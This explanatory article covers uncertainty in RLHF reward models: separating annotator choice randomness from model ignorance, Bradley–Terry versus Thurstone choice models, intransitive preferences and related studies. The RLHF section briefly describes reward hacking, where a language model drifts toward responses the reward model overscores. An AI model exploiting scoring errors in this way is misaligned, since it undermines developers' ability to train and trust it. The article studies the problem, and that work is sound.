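# Separating human choice randomness from model ignorance in reward models

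## Two reasons a reward model can be unsure

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the responses a chatbot could give to a prompt. It learns from comparisons in which an annotator sees a prompt with two candidate responses and picks the better one. From many such picks, the model learns to predict the probability that people would prefer one new response over another. A prediction of 95 per cent is easy to interpret. A prediction of 50 per cent is harder, because it can mean either that people's choices are evenly split or that the model hasn't learned which response they would prefer.

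Suppose a user asks for four lines of verse for a colleague's retirement card. Response A is a joke about golf, response B is sincere and slightly sentimental, and the reward model estimates a 50 per cent chance that an annotator picks A. People may really disagree about this pair, so that about five hundred of a thousand annotators would pick the joke and the model's estimate is right. Or 950 of the thousand might pick the joke, but the model gave the two responses equal scores because its training data contained almost no verse.

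Buying more labels on this pair helps a developer a great deal if the model lacked data, but hardly at all if people disagree. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) concede in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that a system that must decide immediately may have no use for the source of its uncertainty, as Bayesian statisticians often argue. The source starts to matter when the system can postpone the decision, decline it, or collect information first, and developers of reward models can do all of these.

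### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Each training record holds a prompt, the response the annotator picked and the one they rejected. The reward model takes in the prompt and one response at a time and outputs a numerical score. To predict the annotator's pick, developers subtract one response's score from the other's and convert the difference into a probability with an S-shaped function (the Bradley–Terry formula). Equal scores give 50 per cent. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' picks as probable as possible. The penalty on each comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual pick. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, treats this as the standard approach.

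In both of the situations above, a prediction of 50 per cent gives the smallest average penalty. This is true when half of all annotators pick the joke, and also when annotators favour one response by 95 to 5 but the evidence makes A and B equally likely to be the favourite.

Developers use the reward model to train the chatbot's language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. To keep the language model near its starting point, training maximises the average score minus a constant, β, times a measure of how far the model's outputs have drifted from the original. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) restates the known solution to this problem, which multiplies each response's original probability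 by e raised to the power score/β and rescales the results to sum to one. The effect of a scoring error therefore grows exponentially with its size, so a response whose score is too high by 2β ends up about seven times as likely as it should be, relative to responses with correct scores. A language model's drift towards such errors is usually called reward hacking. An obvious defence is to trust the score less where the reward model is unsure, but as the paper points out, a single score doesn't include a measure of its uncertainty.

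### Randomness in the choice, ignorance in the model

Both situations concern the choice probability, which is the chance that a label drawn from a stated population of annotators favours the first response. For the retirement verse, it is 0.5 if people are evenly split and 0.95 if nearly everyone prefers the joke.

Choice randomness is the variation in labels that would remain even if we knew the exact choice probability given the information the model receives. Model ignorance is uncertainty about that probability, which more data or a better model could reduce. Machine learning researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty (relating to chance) and the second epistemic uncertainty (relating to knowledge). Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili is as unsure of the answer as of a coin toss,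 but could look up the word in a dictionary. They also borrow an example from Kull and Flach, in which a weather forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or may give 20 per cent as an uncertain best guess. Model ignorance can therefore accompany any predicted probability, not just an even split.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), the DeepMind paper that set out reward modelling as a research programme, listed uncertainty estimates among the features a reward model should have. These estimates would help pick the cases most worth asking people about, and would let an agent defer to a human or act cautiously when uncertainty was large. The paper noted that Bayesian methods separate irreducible uncertainty from epistemic uncertainty, and that this distinction helps in choosing what to ask. It considered one agent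 and one user and set aside the question of whose preferences to learn, so it did not cover disagreement between people, which is a large part of the difficulty today.

Later work ties the two terms to particular measurements. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) treats variability among annotators as aleatoric uncertainty and disagreement within an ensemble (a set of separately trained models) as epistemic uncertainty. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes reward models that output a distribution of rewards, and interprets the variance of that distribution as "the intrinsic ambiguity in human data", though "intrinsic" may be too strong.

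### Variation within people, between people, and out of sight

An even split on the retirement verse could come from a thousand people who each waver and might choose differently if asked again next week, or from two camps of five hundred with firm and opposite tastes. The first case is within-person variation, in which the same annotator answers the same comparison differently on different occasions. The second is between-person variation, in which different annotators have different choice probabilities for the same comparison. A reward model whose only inputs are the prompt and the responses cannot distinguish the two, so both count as choice randomness for that model.

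In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is the clearest example, since developers usually pool labels anonymously. The instructions can also be hidden context. In one well-known Anthropic dataset, annotators judged some comparisons for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, but a model trained on the pooled data does not receive the criterion used for each comparison.

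The main example is an assistant that helps high-school students with college admissions. The company that runs it asks customers whether they like to see information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are from high-income families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. This omission helps the majority only slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

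Suppose 80 per cent of the customers are high-income and, for simplicity, that all of them prefer other content while every low-income customer prefers the grant information. The choice probability for the grant response is then 0.2. A reward model with unlimited data will predict 0.2 and have no ignorance left, although no individual customer has a choice probability of 0.2. If income is added as an input, the choice probability becomes 0 for high-income customers and 1 for low-income customers. The randomness disappears because all of it came from differences between customers, which the model can now learn.

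Adding an input leaves the model less data for each group of people. Only about twenty of the hundred labels come from low-income customers, so the model has a fifth of the data from which to learn what they want. If the new input is the individual annotator's identity, the model may have two or three labels per person, and none for a newcomer. Hüllermeier and Waegeman state the general rule that describing each case with more features lowers aleatoric uncertainty and raises epistemic uncertainty, because the model becomes harder to fit. They cite Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who held that the two terms have a clear meaning only within a given model of the problem. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, adds that extra features lower the randomness only on average. In its example, a property's chance of sale looks close to zero on the recorded features,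 but learning that it is a penthouse on Park Avenue moves the chance towards 0.5, which makes that sale less predictable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues treat none of the randomness in human choices as intrinsic. In their formal model, the annotator always picks the response with the higher value given the full context, and the choice probability is the average of these picks over the contexts that the reward model does not receive. The model also covers an annotator who wavers, if the momentary error in judging each response counts as another hidden variable. This is mathematically convenient, but some randomness remains in practice because a developer cannot record a lapse of attention the way they can record an annotator's income or identity.

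### Splitting the uncertainty into bits

The most widely used way to put numbers on the two kinds starts from a collection of plausible models. Suppose a developer has several reward models that all fit the training data, and each gives its own probability p that annotators prefer response A. The entropy of a prediction, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 1 for an even split and 0 for a certain outcome. The decomposition is then

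total uncertainty = H(average prediction)

choice randomness = average of H(each prediction)

model ignorance = total uncertainty − choice randomness.

Three collections with the same average show how it works.

| Plausible predictions | Average | Total (bits) | Choice randomness (bits) | Model ignorance (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
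| every value from 0 to 1, equally weighted | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |

When both members predict 0.5, the whole bit of uncertainty counts as randomness in the annotators' choices. When one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, each prediction is fairly confident, and more than half of the bit comes from the disagreement between them.

The remainder is the amount of information that one new label would give, on average, about which member is right. If the 0.9 model and the 0.1 model start with equal weight, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is right. When one annotator picks A, Bayes' rule shifts the weights to 90 and 10 per cent, which have an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the label has given 0.53 bits of information. If both members are at 0.5, a label gives no information about which is right.

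Hüllermeier and Waegeman use the example in the bottom row of the table to show how averaging loses information. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who considers every possible bias equally plausible both give heads a probability of one half, so that probability alone is not enough to tell them apart.

Variance can replace entropy as the measure of uncertainty, and *RewardUQ* gives both versions. For the members at 0.9 and 0.1, the total variance of the label is 0.25, of which 0.09 is randomness and 0.16 is ignorance. Ignorance is then 64 per cent of the total, compared with 53 per cent with entropy, so the proportions depend partly on the measure used.

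They also depend on what the members represent. If the two members are annotators instead of models, one who picks A nine times in ten and one who picks it one time in ten, the arithmetic is the same, but 0.47 bits is variation within each person's choices and 0.53 bits is variation between people. For a model that does not receive the annotator's identity, the full 1 bit counts as choice randomness.

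The phrase "reward uncertainty" is also ambiguous, since one paper can use it to mean ignorance and another to mean randomness. *RewardUQ* explains that under the standard recipe, each response has one fixed true score and all the randomness comes from the annotator's choice, so any uncertainty about a score is ignorance. Some other reward models treat the score itself as a random draw from a bell curve, so a wide spread of scores represents randomness.

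### How good the numbers are

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that this vocabulary is overloaded. Researchers have used "aleatoric" for the spread in the training labels, the spread in the test data, the uncertainty a model would still have after unlimited data, and the average entropy of the model's current predictions. These quantities can all differ, and a developer can compute only the last from the model at hand.

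In the table, a model that has no data and weights every choice probability equally gives 0.72 bits of choice randomness for the retirement verse. That figure comes only from the model's starting assumptions, so it can be wrong. The correct figure is 1 bit if annotators split evenly and 0.29 bits if 95 per cent prefer the joke. In the second case, data could remove 0.71 bits of ignorance, but the formula gives 0.28.

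Bickford Smith and colleagues show the same thing in experiments designed to favor the formula. They used very simple models that allowed exact Bayesian calculations and were certain to reach the truth eventually. They then compared the estimated ignorance with the reduction in uncertainty that unlimited data would bring. The estimate could be far off after few observations, which is when people most want it, and the error faded as data accumulated. In some earlier experiments that they cite, treating all of the current uncertainty as reducible would have been more accurate than using the estimate.

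They would drop the aleatoric–epistemic distinction but keep much of what people use it for. They propose deriving uncertainty from the decision at stake and the loss from getting it wrong. Squared error leads to variance and logarithmic loss leads to entropy, which removes the arbitrary choice between 64 and 53 per cent. Uncertainty can still be split into reducible and irreducible parts, provided one states how the model learns and how new data will arrive. The remainder in the formula, known as the BALD score in work on choosing training data, is still useful for deciding which label to collect next. In their comparisons it did this better than total entropy, even though it was the worse estimate of what unlimited data would achieve. They suggest this is because it tracks the gain from the next observation fairly well, which is most of what choosing labels requires.

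Their objection is a bigger problem for the usual way of computing choice randomness than for the definition given above. The choice probability describes a population of annotators, and a researcher can estimate it without a reward model by asking many people about the same pair. The entropy figures are a model's estimates of that quantity, and they need to be checked against people's actual choices.

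Defining model ignorance as the uncertainty that more data would remove is imprecise, because it depends on which data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that some ignorance survives any amount of data of the usual sort. In its construction, every training example comes from one region, where labels are fair coin tosses, but the model is asked about another region, where a single hidden fact determines the label. The decomposition correctly assigns the full bit of uncertainty about that label to ignorance. A million more examples from the training region would not reduce it, while one example from the other region would remove it.

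The retirement verse can be a case of this kind. If annotators never label verse, and taste in other kinds of text doesn't predict taste in verse, then a dataset ten times larger will not help. If verse turns up once in ten thousand prompts, more data does reduce the ignorance, but it takes about ten thousand ordinary labels to reduce it as much as one label on a poem would.

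## Choosing a model of human choice

Annotators compare most pairs of responses once or never, which is too few times to measure how often people choose one over the other. A reward model instead estimates this frequency using a formula that converts score differences into probabilities. The formula is in effect a theory of why people's choices vary. If the theory is wrong, the model's estimate of how random those choices are will be wrong too, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

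The usual theory of human choice comes from the psychology of perception. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone described what happens when a person repeatedly compares two sensations, such as the brightness of two lights. As Moscati recounts in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, the person sometimes calls the first light brighter and sometimes the second, because of distraction, errors of judgement or changes in sensitivity. Thurstone ranked as brighter the light that people called brighter more than half the time.

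Economists later applied the same idea to preferences and called it the random utility model. Each option has a value made up of a fixed part and a random part:

value of A = r_A + ε_A

value of B = r_B + ε_B.

Here r is the score and ε is the noise. The person picks the option with the higher r + ε. Feng, Li and Wang (2015), in *Analysis of Discrete Choice Models*, credit Thurstone with the model and say the noise can represent what an individual doesn't know about the options, or differences in taste across a population.

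Reward modelling papers have used both readings. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that every annotator decides deterministically but has a personal bias for or against each response, so the randomness comes from which annotator happens to see the pair. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give each annotator a personal set of values and add noise to those values, so one annotator's choice is itself random. Both assumptions lead to the same formula for a single choice, so using the formula doesn't commit anyone to a view about whether the randomness comes from variation between annotators or within each one.

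### From noise to a probability

The reward margin is d = r_A − r_B. A person picks A when r_A + ε_A exceeds r_B + ε_B, where ε_A and ε_B are random noise. The probability of picking A is therefore the probability that ε_B − ε_A is less than d, and it depends on the distribution of the noise.

Thurstone used Gaussian noise, the ordinary bell curve. If the noise on each response is independent and has standard deviation s, the difference is also Gaussian, with standard deviation s√2. Then

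P(A over B) = Φ(d / (s√2)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, fits this model to the choices of 303 Vienna students about where to spend a semester abroad, with units that give the difference a standard deviation of 1. London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561, so the model predicts that Φ(0.421), or 66 per cent, would choose London over Paris. In the data 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting the undecided equally also gives London 66 per cent.

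The Bradley–Terry model follows from Gumbel noise, which has a lopsided bell shape with a longer tail to the right. The chance that a Gumbel draw falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). If the noise on A is x, A wins whenever the noise on B is below x + d. Averaging over all the values x could take gives

P(A over B) = ∫ e^(−x) · exp(−e^(−x)) · exp(−e^(−(x+d))) dx,

where the first two factors are the Gumbel density. Substituting t = e^(−x) turns this into

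P(A over B) = ∫ exp(−t(1 + e^(−d))) dt, for t from 0 to infinity,

= 1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

This is the S-shaped function from the previous section. It implies that the log-odds of choosing A equal d. A margin of 1.39 gives odds of e^1.39, which is about 4 to 1, or a probability of 80 per cent.

The two kinds of noise give nearly the same curve. In the table, the curves are scaled to agree at 80 per cent, where the margin is 1.39 for Bradley–Terry and 0.84 for Thurstone in Cattelan's units. Both margins are then multiplied by the same factor.

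| Margin relative to an 80 per cent pair | Bradley–Terry | Thurstone |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 66.7% | 66.3% |
| Equal | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Double | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| Triple | 98.5% | 99.4% |

The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models differ mainly on pairs where one response is strongly preferred. If both predict an 80/20 split at a given margin, then at triple that margin Bradley–Terry predicts about 15 dissenting labels in a thousand and Thurstone about 6. Few datasets have enough labels on any one pair to detect this difference, and practitioners usually choose Bradley–Terry because its formula is simpler.

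Training fits the scores by minimising

loss = −(1/n) Σ log [1 / (1 + e^(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))],

where the sum runs over the n comparisons. Suppose 80 per cent of annotators prefer A. With natural logarithms, a margin of 1.39 costs 0.22 on each label for A and 1.61 on each label for B, an average of 0.50. Equal scores would cost 0.69 on every label. A margin of 3, which predicts 95 per cent, would cost 0.65 on average, because the confident prediction pays heavily for the 20 per cent who disagree. Given enough labels on this one pair, training settles at 1.39.

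For a single pair, Bradley–Terry can match any probability between 0 and 1. Its assumptions start to matter when one set of scores has to fit many pairs.

### What Bradley–Terry assumes

The model gives every response to a prompt one score, which is the same whoever is judging. It also assumes the same amount of noise for every response and annotator, drawn independently each time. Under these assumptions, if annotators prefer A to B with odds of 4 to 1 and B to C with odds of 4 to 1, they must prefer A to C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94 per cent of the time. A developer can therefore predict the preference between A and C without any labels on that pair. This is a large part of the model's appeal, since reward-model data are sparse. Sun and colleagues contrast these data with a public chatbot leaderboard on which 130 systems took part in 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a typical response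 in reward-model training appears in just one.

Multiplying odds can also give badly wrong predictions. In the retirement card example from the previous section, people might split evenly between the golf joke and the sincere verse. The joke contains a spelling mistake, and a third candidate corrects it. Perhaps 95 per cent of people would choose the corrected joke over the original, which is odds of 19 to 1. Because the original joke and the verse are tied, Bradley–Terry then implies that 95 per cent would also choose the corrected joke over the verse. But hardly anyone who wanted a sincere card would switch because of one corrected spelling.

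Independent noise is at fault here. Someone who dislikes golf jokes dislikes both versions, so the random parts of their values rise and fall together and mostly cancel when the person compares them. Thurstone's model can allow for this. With a correlation ρ between the two noise terms, the probability becomes

P(A over B) = Φ(d / √(s_A² + s_B² − 2ρ s_A s_B)).

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two jokes and none between either joke and the sincere verse. If the corrected joke scores 0.23 higher than each alternative, it has a 95 per cent chance of being chosen over the original and a 57 per cent chance of being chosen over the sincere verse, which is much more believable. However, the model has to estimate how similar the noise is for every pair of responses.

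The joke example relies on a more general assumption, independence from irrelevant alternatives, which holds that the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available. Feng and colleagues give the Gumbel formula for any number of options, in which each option's probability is proportional to e raised to its score (divided by the noise scale). The ratio of two options' probabilities therefore depends on no other option's score. If an annotator had to pick the best of three cards and the third was a near copy of the joke, the formula would give each card a third of the choices. A more natural guess is that the two jokes would split the half that one joke had before. Developers who collect rankings of several responses face this problem because the usual model for rankings (Plackett–Luce) applies the same formula repeatedly.

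Finally, single scores force preferences to be transitive. If A scores above B and B above C, then A scores above C, so most people must prefer A to C. In *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of training methods, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) hold that real preferences break this rule when different attributes decide different comparisons. For example, an annotator might ignore small differences in accuracy and pick the better-written response. Given three responses, each a little better written and a little less accurate than the one before, the annotator prefers the second to the first and the third to the second. But the annotator prefers the first to the third, because the gap in accuracy between them is too big to ignore.

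### Scores come in units of noise

With a noise scale of η, the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing one response over another is 1 / (1 + e^(−d/η)), where d is the difference between their scores. Doubling every score and doubling η leaves every probability unchanged. If people choose one response 80 per cent of the time, the difference could be 1.39 with η = 1, 2.77 with η = 2, or 13.9 with η = 10. These possibilities fit the data equally well however many comparisons are collected, so developers fix the scale by convention. Dong and colleagues set it to 1, and Sun and colleagues note that any constant scale can be absorbed into the scores. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt also leaves the probabilities unchanged. As Cattelan points out, two people can give identical comparisons even if one likes every option and the other dislikes them all.

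This is harmless as long as the noise is the same everywhere. If it isn't, the scores mix up how much people care with how consistently they choose. Suppose the better response is one unit more valuable on both coding and poetry prompts, but annotators judge code with a noise scale of 0.5 and poetry with a scale of 2. They pick the better response 88 per cent of the time for code and 62 per cent for poetry. A reward model with its noise fixed at 1 learns a margin of 2 for code and 0.5 for poetry. A chatbot trained on its scores will then get four times as much reward for improving its code as for an equal improvement in its poems.

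In a related analysis, Sun and colleagues assume that an annotator's chance of choosing correctly rises with the gap in value between two responses, at a rate β that represents the annotator's ability. They also assume that the values of responses to one prompt are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The average share of correct labels then depends only on the product βσ. It is 67 per cent when β²σ² is 1 and 84 per cent when it is 10. More able annotators and more varied responses raise this share in the same way, so a low rate of agreement alone doesn't show that annotators were careless.

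Economists have met the same difficulty in measuring attitudes to risk. Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, estimated how risk-averse each person in an earlier experiment was. When they assumed the same noise for everyone in a standard model based on expected utility, the estimates were compressed into a narrow range. Letting the noise differ between people widened the range and made the estimates mostly consistent with those from other models. The compression arose partly because the size of utility differences changes with risk aversion. A version of the model that measured value in money gave similar estimates whether or not the noise varied between people, but reward models have no equivalent of money.

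### Why one person chooses differently on different days

So far the noise has been a mathematical device. Psychologists and economists have proposed several accounts of what it might correspond to in one person's mind.

An annotator may have a stable preference but evaluate the responses with error, for example by skimming one of them. The preference itself may also change with mood or with what the annotator has just read. Or the annotator may know which response is better but occasionally click the wrong button, which economists call a tremble. Finally, people may randomise on purpose, because someone torn between two options may want some of each, as a hedge or to avoid regret.

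How to use the same 80 per cent depends on which of these accounts is right. If the other 20 per cent is error, the best response is the one that the person prefers on reflection. If preferences change, that person wants the other response one time in five. Slips also limit the score margin between responses. If annotators pick at random 4 per cent of the time, even a unanimous preference yields only 98 per cent agreement, which Bradley–Terry converts into a margin of about 3.9, however much better the winning response is.

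The accounts can be told apart to some extent by repeating questions, as the table shows.

| Account | Answers vary when repeats are far apart | Answers vary when repeats are consecutive | Sometimes picks a plainly worse option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy evaluation | Yes | No, unless the person evaluates afresh | Yes |
| Changing preferences | Yes | No, unless preferences change within moments | No |
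| Slips | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberate randomisation | Yes | Yes | No |

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee ran one of the first such experiments at Harvard from February to May 1949 and published it in 1951. According to Moscati, ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard repeatedly decided whether to accept small gambles. The experimenters showed them a poker dice hand and told them the odds of beating it. A participant who accepted rolled five dice, won a stated sum between 2.5 cents and $5.07 for beating the hand, and lost 5 cents otherwise.

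Economic theory at the time assumed that a person either prefers a gamble or doesn't. Mosteller and Nogee found that their participants were "not so consistent", and that preference came in degrees. They borrowed Thurstone's method and called a person indifferent to a gamble if they accepted it half of the time. This let them draw a curve of the value of money for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. They used the curves to predict choices between more complicated gambles, and reported that the predictions were worse than they had hoped but went in the right direction. The result is consistent with noisy evaluation, in which choices vary most when the options are close in value, but it is equally consistent with slowly changing preferences, since the sessions ran over several months.

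In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) looked for cycles in people's choices by giving participants ten pairs of monetary gambles twenty times each, with decoy questions in between. Many of them gave different answers to the same question, and Tversky reported "consistent and predictable intransitivities" in their majority choices. The main experiment had only eight participants, whom Tversky had selected because they were the most intransitive in a preliminary test, so it shows at most that such people exist.

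Even that conclusion is open to dispute. *Transitivity of preferences*, a later reanalysis of many such studies, points out that a person whose preferences change can produce a cycle in their majority choices even if their ranking is transitive at every moment. The reanalysis found that much of the data fits random switching between transitive rankings. On this reading, Tversky's experiment is evidence for changing preferences.

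*Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2015) reports the most direct test of deliberate randomisation. In the experiment, 80 students in Los Angeles chose between lotteries that paid in tokens worth five cents each. In the main part on repeated choice, each of ten questions appeared three times in its basic form, spaced well apart and without warning. Later, the students answered seven of these questions three times in a row, knowing that the questions would repeat. Only one randomly chosen round counted for payment, so students could not diversify their payoffs across rounds.

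When the repeats were far apart, 90 per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71 per cent did so even when the repeats were consecutive. On some questions the students could also pay one token to let a simulated coin decide, and 29 per cent did so at least once. Most of those who varied their consecutive answers said in a questionnaire that they had done it on purpose, usually to hedge. Agranov and Ortoleva classify 61 per cent of the students as fitting only deliberate randomisation, 23 per cent as fitting changing preferences or noisy evaluation, and 6 per cent as fully consistent. The rest fit none of these patterns.

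The classification assumes that preferences and evaluations stay the same when a question is repeated. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data can't rule out a random utility model with fresh noise at each question, which is how Dong and colleagues describe an annotator. Adeney's *Motivating Mixtures* also disputes the emphasis on hedging. In an experiment designed to separate the reasons people choose mixtures of two lotteries, ordinary randomness in choice accounted for most of the observations, and a real preference for mixing accounted for only a small share. Annotators also have less reason to hedge than gamblers do, because a student in the lottery experiment received the outcome of a choice, while an annotator who labels a stranger's retirement card does not.

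Another result from the same experiment matters more for reward models: nearly all of the variation came from questions without an obvious winner. Given a choice between 98 tokens for certain and 103 tokens for certain, none of the 80 students ever changed their answer. Given a choice between an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens and four equally likely prizes of 32, 45, 45 and 56, 45 per cent changed their answer across the distant repeats. The average payouts differ by about 5 tokens in both questions. Even when Agranov and Ortoleva accounted for each student's estimated attitude to risk, the gap in value couldn't explain why the second type of question produced so much more variation.

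So the randomness depended on how hard the options were to compare, as well as on how far apart they were in value. As with the spelling mistake in the golf joke, a small improvement decides the choice when everything else is equal but has little effect when the options differ in several ways. This is evidence against any model in which the margin alone determines the choice probability. It is also evidence against slips as a main cause, since a fixed rate of slips would show up on easy questions too. A later section covers studies that bear on whether annotators behave this way when they repeat comparisons of chatbot responses.

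### One person or many

Bradley–Terry is a special case of a random utility model. In the most general version, the noise can have any distribution and any correlation between options. Such a model is equivalent to drawing a complete ranking of the options at random and choosing whichever option ranks higher.

A random utility model draws a ranking at random for each choice. This makes obvious sense for a population, where each person has a ranking and the draw picks a person, but it is a stranger description of an individual. In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid (2023) imagine a politician who, each time an issue comes up, is equally likely to argue as a firm Republican or an astute socialist. The politician fits a random utility model exactly, but few would call the behaviour rational. Ok and Tserenjigmid conclude that the model describes a coherent individual only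 if the rankings it draws from have enough in common.

The same freedom allows cycles. Weak stochastic transitivity is the mild requirement that if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time. Suppose the candidates for the retirement card are a joke, a sincere verse and a limerick, and that annotators come in three equally common types:

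| Type | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Joke | Sincere | Limerick |
| 2 | Sincere | Limerick | Joke |
| 3 | Limerick | Joke | Sincere |

Two thirds of the annotators prefer the joke to the sincere verse, two thirds prefer the sincere verse to the limerick, and two thirds prefer the limerick to the joke. Each annotator's preferences are transitive, but the majority preferences form a cycle. If one person drew one of these annotators' rankings at random each morning, their choices over many days would show the same cycle. Ok and Tserenjigmid found similar cases in real data. Of the 26 people in Tversky's experiment and a later replication, 4 violated weak stochastic transitivity but still fitted a random utility model.

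Random utility models limit how strong such cycles can be. In any single ranking, at most two of the three statements "joke beats sincere", "sincere beats limerick" and "limerick beats joke" can be true. Averaged over all rankings, the three probabilities therefore add up to at most 2. Three probabilities of two thirds reach this limit exactly. If a researcher measured 70 per cent on all three comparisons, no random utility model could explain the result, and at least some people would have to hold cyclical preferences themselves.

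Some people apparently have cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) used a mathematical paradox to build sets of lotteries in which each lottery is likely to pay more than the next, and the last is likely to pay more than the first. Cycles could be the most common pattern of preference over these lotteries, even after allowing for random but transitive choice. The lotteries were designed to test for cycles, and ordinary pairs of chatbot responses may rarely have this structure.

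Bradley–Terry cannot fit even the milder, two-thirds cycle, as Dong and colleagues show with the same numbers. Each two-thirds preference requires a reward margin of log 2, about 0.69, so the three margins would have to add up to 2.08. But the margins between scores around a cycle always add up to zero. The best training can do is give all three responses the same score and predict 50 per cent for every pair.

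Even unlimited data would not move those predictions from 50 per cent. If a developer trained several Bradley–Terry models, they would all predict 50 per cent, and the decomposition from the previous section would count the whole bit of uncertainty as choice randomness, when the true figure is 0.92 bits. The difference is small here, but it comes from using a model of the wrong form, which is neither choice randomness nor model ignorance as the decomposition measures them.

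### When only the order matters

The strongest case for keeping Bradley–Terry, or something even simpler, is that many uses of a reward model don't require choice probabilities. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model must above all be order-consistent, ranking any two responses the same way as their true values do. If a chatbot writes sixteen responses and the reward model picks the best, any increasing transformation of the scores leads to the same pick, regardless of whether the noise was Gumbel or Gaussian or whether the scale was right.

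They take the argument further by dropping the comparison structure. Their alternative is an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won or lost its comparison, with the classifier's log-odds used as the score. They compared the two approaches in more than 12,000 training runs, with six language models and varying amounts of label noise, and concluded that the classifier is a workable and more flexible substitute.

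The argument has limits even when the goal is only to order responses correctly. The guarantee applies if the model agrees with more than 85 per cent of the labels. But if people choose the more popular response 80 per cent of the time, no model can agree with more than 80 per cent of new labels on average, however well it knows what people want. The guarantee therefore covers data with little choice randomness, where it is least needed. Reinforcement learning also uses more than the order. It weights responses by the exponential of their scores, so stretching the scores changes the trained chatbot even if the order stays the same.

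The order of the scores is not enough to tell a split population from an ignorant model. The 80 per cent pair has a margin of 1.39. Halving every score changes the prediction to 67 per cent, and doubling every score changes it to 94 per cent, but the ranking of the responses stays the same. A pair on which people divide 52 to 48 also has the same order as one on which they divide 99 to 1. Sun and colleagues describe a calibrated probability as a potentially harder target than accuracy, and do not claim that an order-consistent score provides one.

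### Models that allow cycles

A general preference model takes the prompt and both responses together and outputs the choice probability for that pair, without scoring each response separately. The probabilities for different pairs don't have to fit on a single scale, so the model can represent the three-way cycle. It can also predict 95 per cent for the corrected joke against the original and 57 per cent against the sincere verse. This second ability may be more useful for estimating choice randomness, because hard-to-compare pairs are probably far more common than cycles.

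For a hundred responses to one prompt, Bradley–Terry needs a hundred scores, while a model that predicts each pair directly needs 4,950 probabilities. Labels on A against B and on B against C are no longer enough to estimate the probability for A against C. The neural network has to generalise from similar pairs, and with sparse data it will often have less evidence to use. Greater freedom in fitting the choice probability is therefore likely to increase model ignorance about it. The probabilities of A over B and B over A also no longer add up to 1 automatically, so the developer has to build this rule in or hope that training teaches it.

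There is also no longer a highest score to aim for. Raheja and Pochhi describe the main replacement, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two chatbots. The goal is a chatbot whose responses people would prefer to any rival's at least half the time. For the retirement card, the solution is to offer the joke, the sincere verse and the limerick a third of the time each. Each card wins half its comparisons against that mixture, so no rival can do better. This is a reasonable answer for a population, but the lack of a single best card may disappoint a user who asks for one.

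Dong and colleagues offer a way to judge when the trade is worthwhile by splitting a scalar reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. The first comes from features too coarse to distinguish responses that people treat differently. The second comes from preferences that no set of scores can fit, and it tends to grow as finer features reveal more cycles. On three datasets of real preferences, the total was often lowest with features of intermediate detail. Finer features should not worsen the best achievable fit, because a flexible enough model could ignore the extra detail, so the rise in loss beyond that point probably reflects how the models were trained. The split is still useful for diagnosis, because if the second part is small, a general preference model has little to gain from representing cycles.

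### Which model for which purpose

Bradley–Terry is a sensible starting point when labels are sparse, as long as someone checks its probabilities against several people's choices on the same pairs. The table lists situations in which it makes more sense to use another model or to expect less of Bradley–Terry.

| Purpose or situation | Suitable model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several responses | Bradley–Terry, or a classifier that preserves the order | The probabilities may be far off |
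| Predicting choice probabilities from sparse labels | Bradley–Terry | It assumes equal, independent noise on every response |
| Comparing near copies, or mixing easy and hard subjects | Thurstone with unequal or correlated noise | There is more to estimate, and one noise level is still a convention |
| Allowing for careless labels | Bradley–Terry with an added rate of slips | Slips are hard to tell from real minority preferences |
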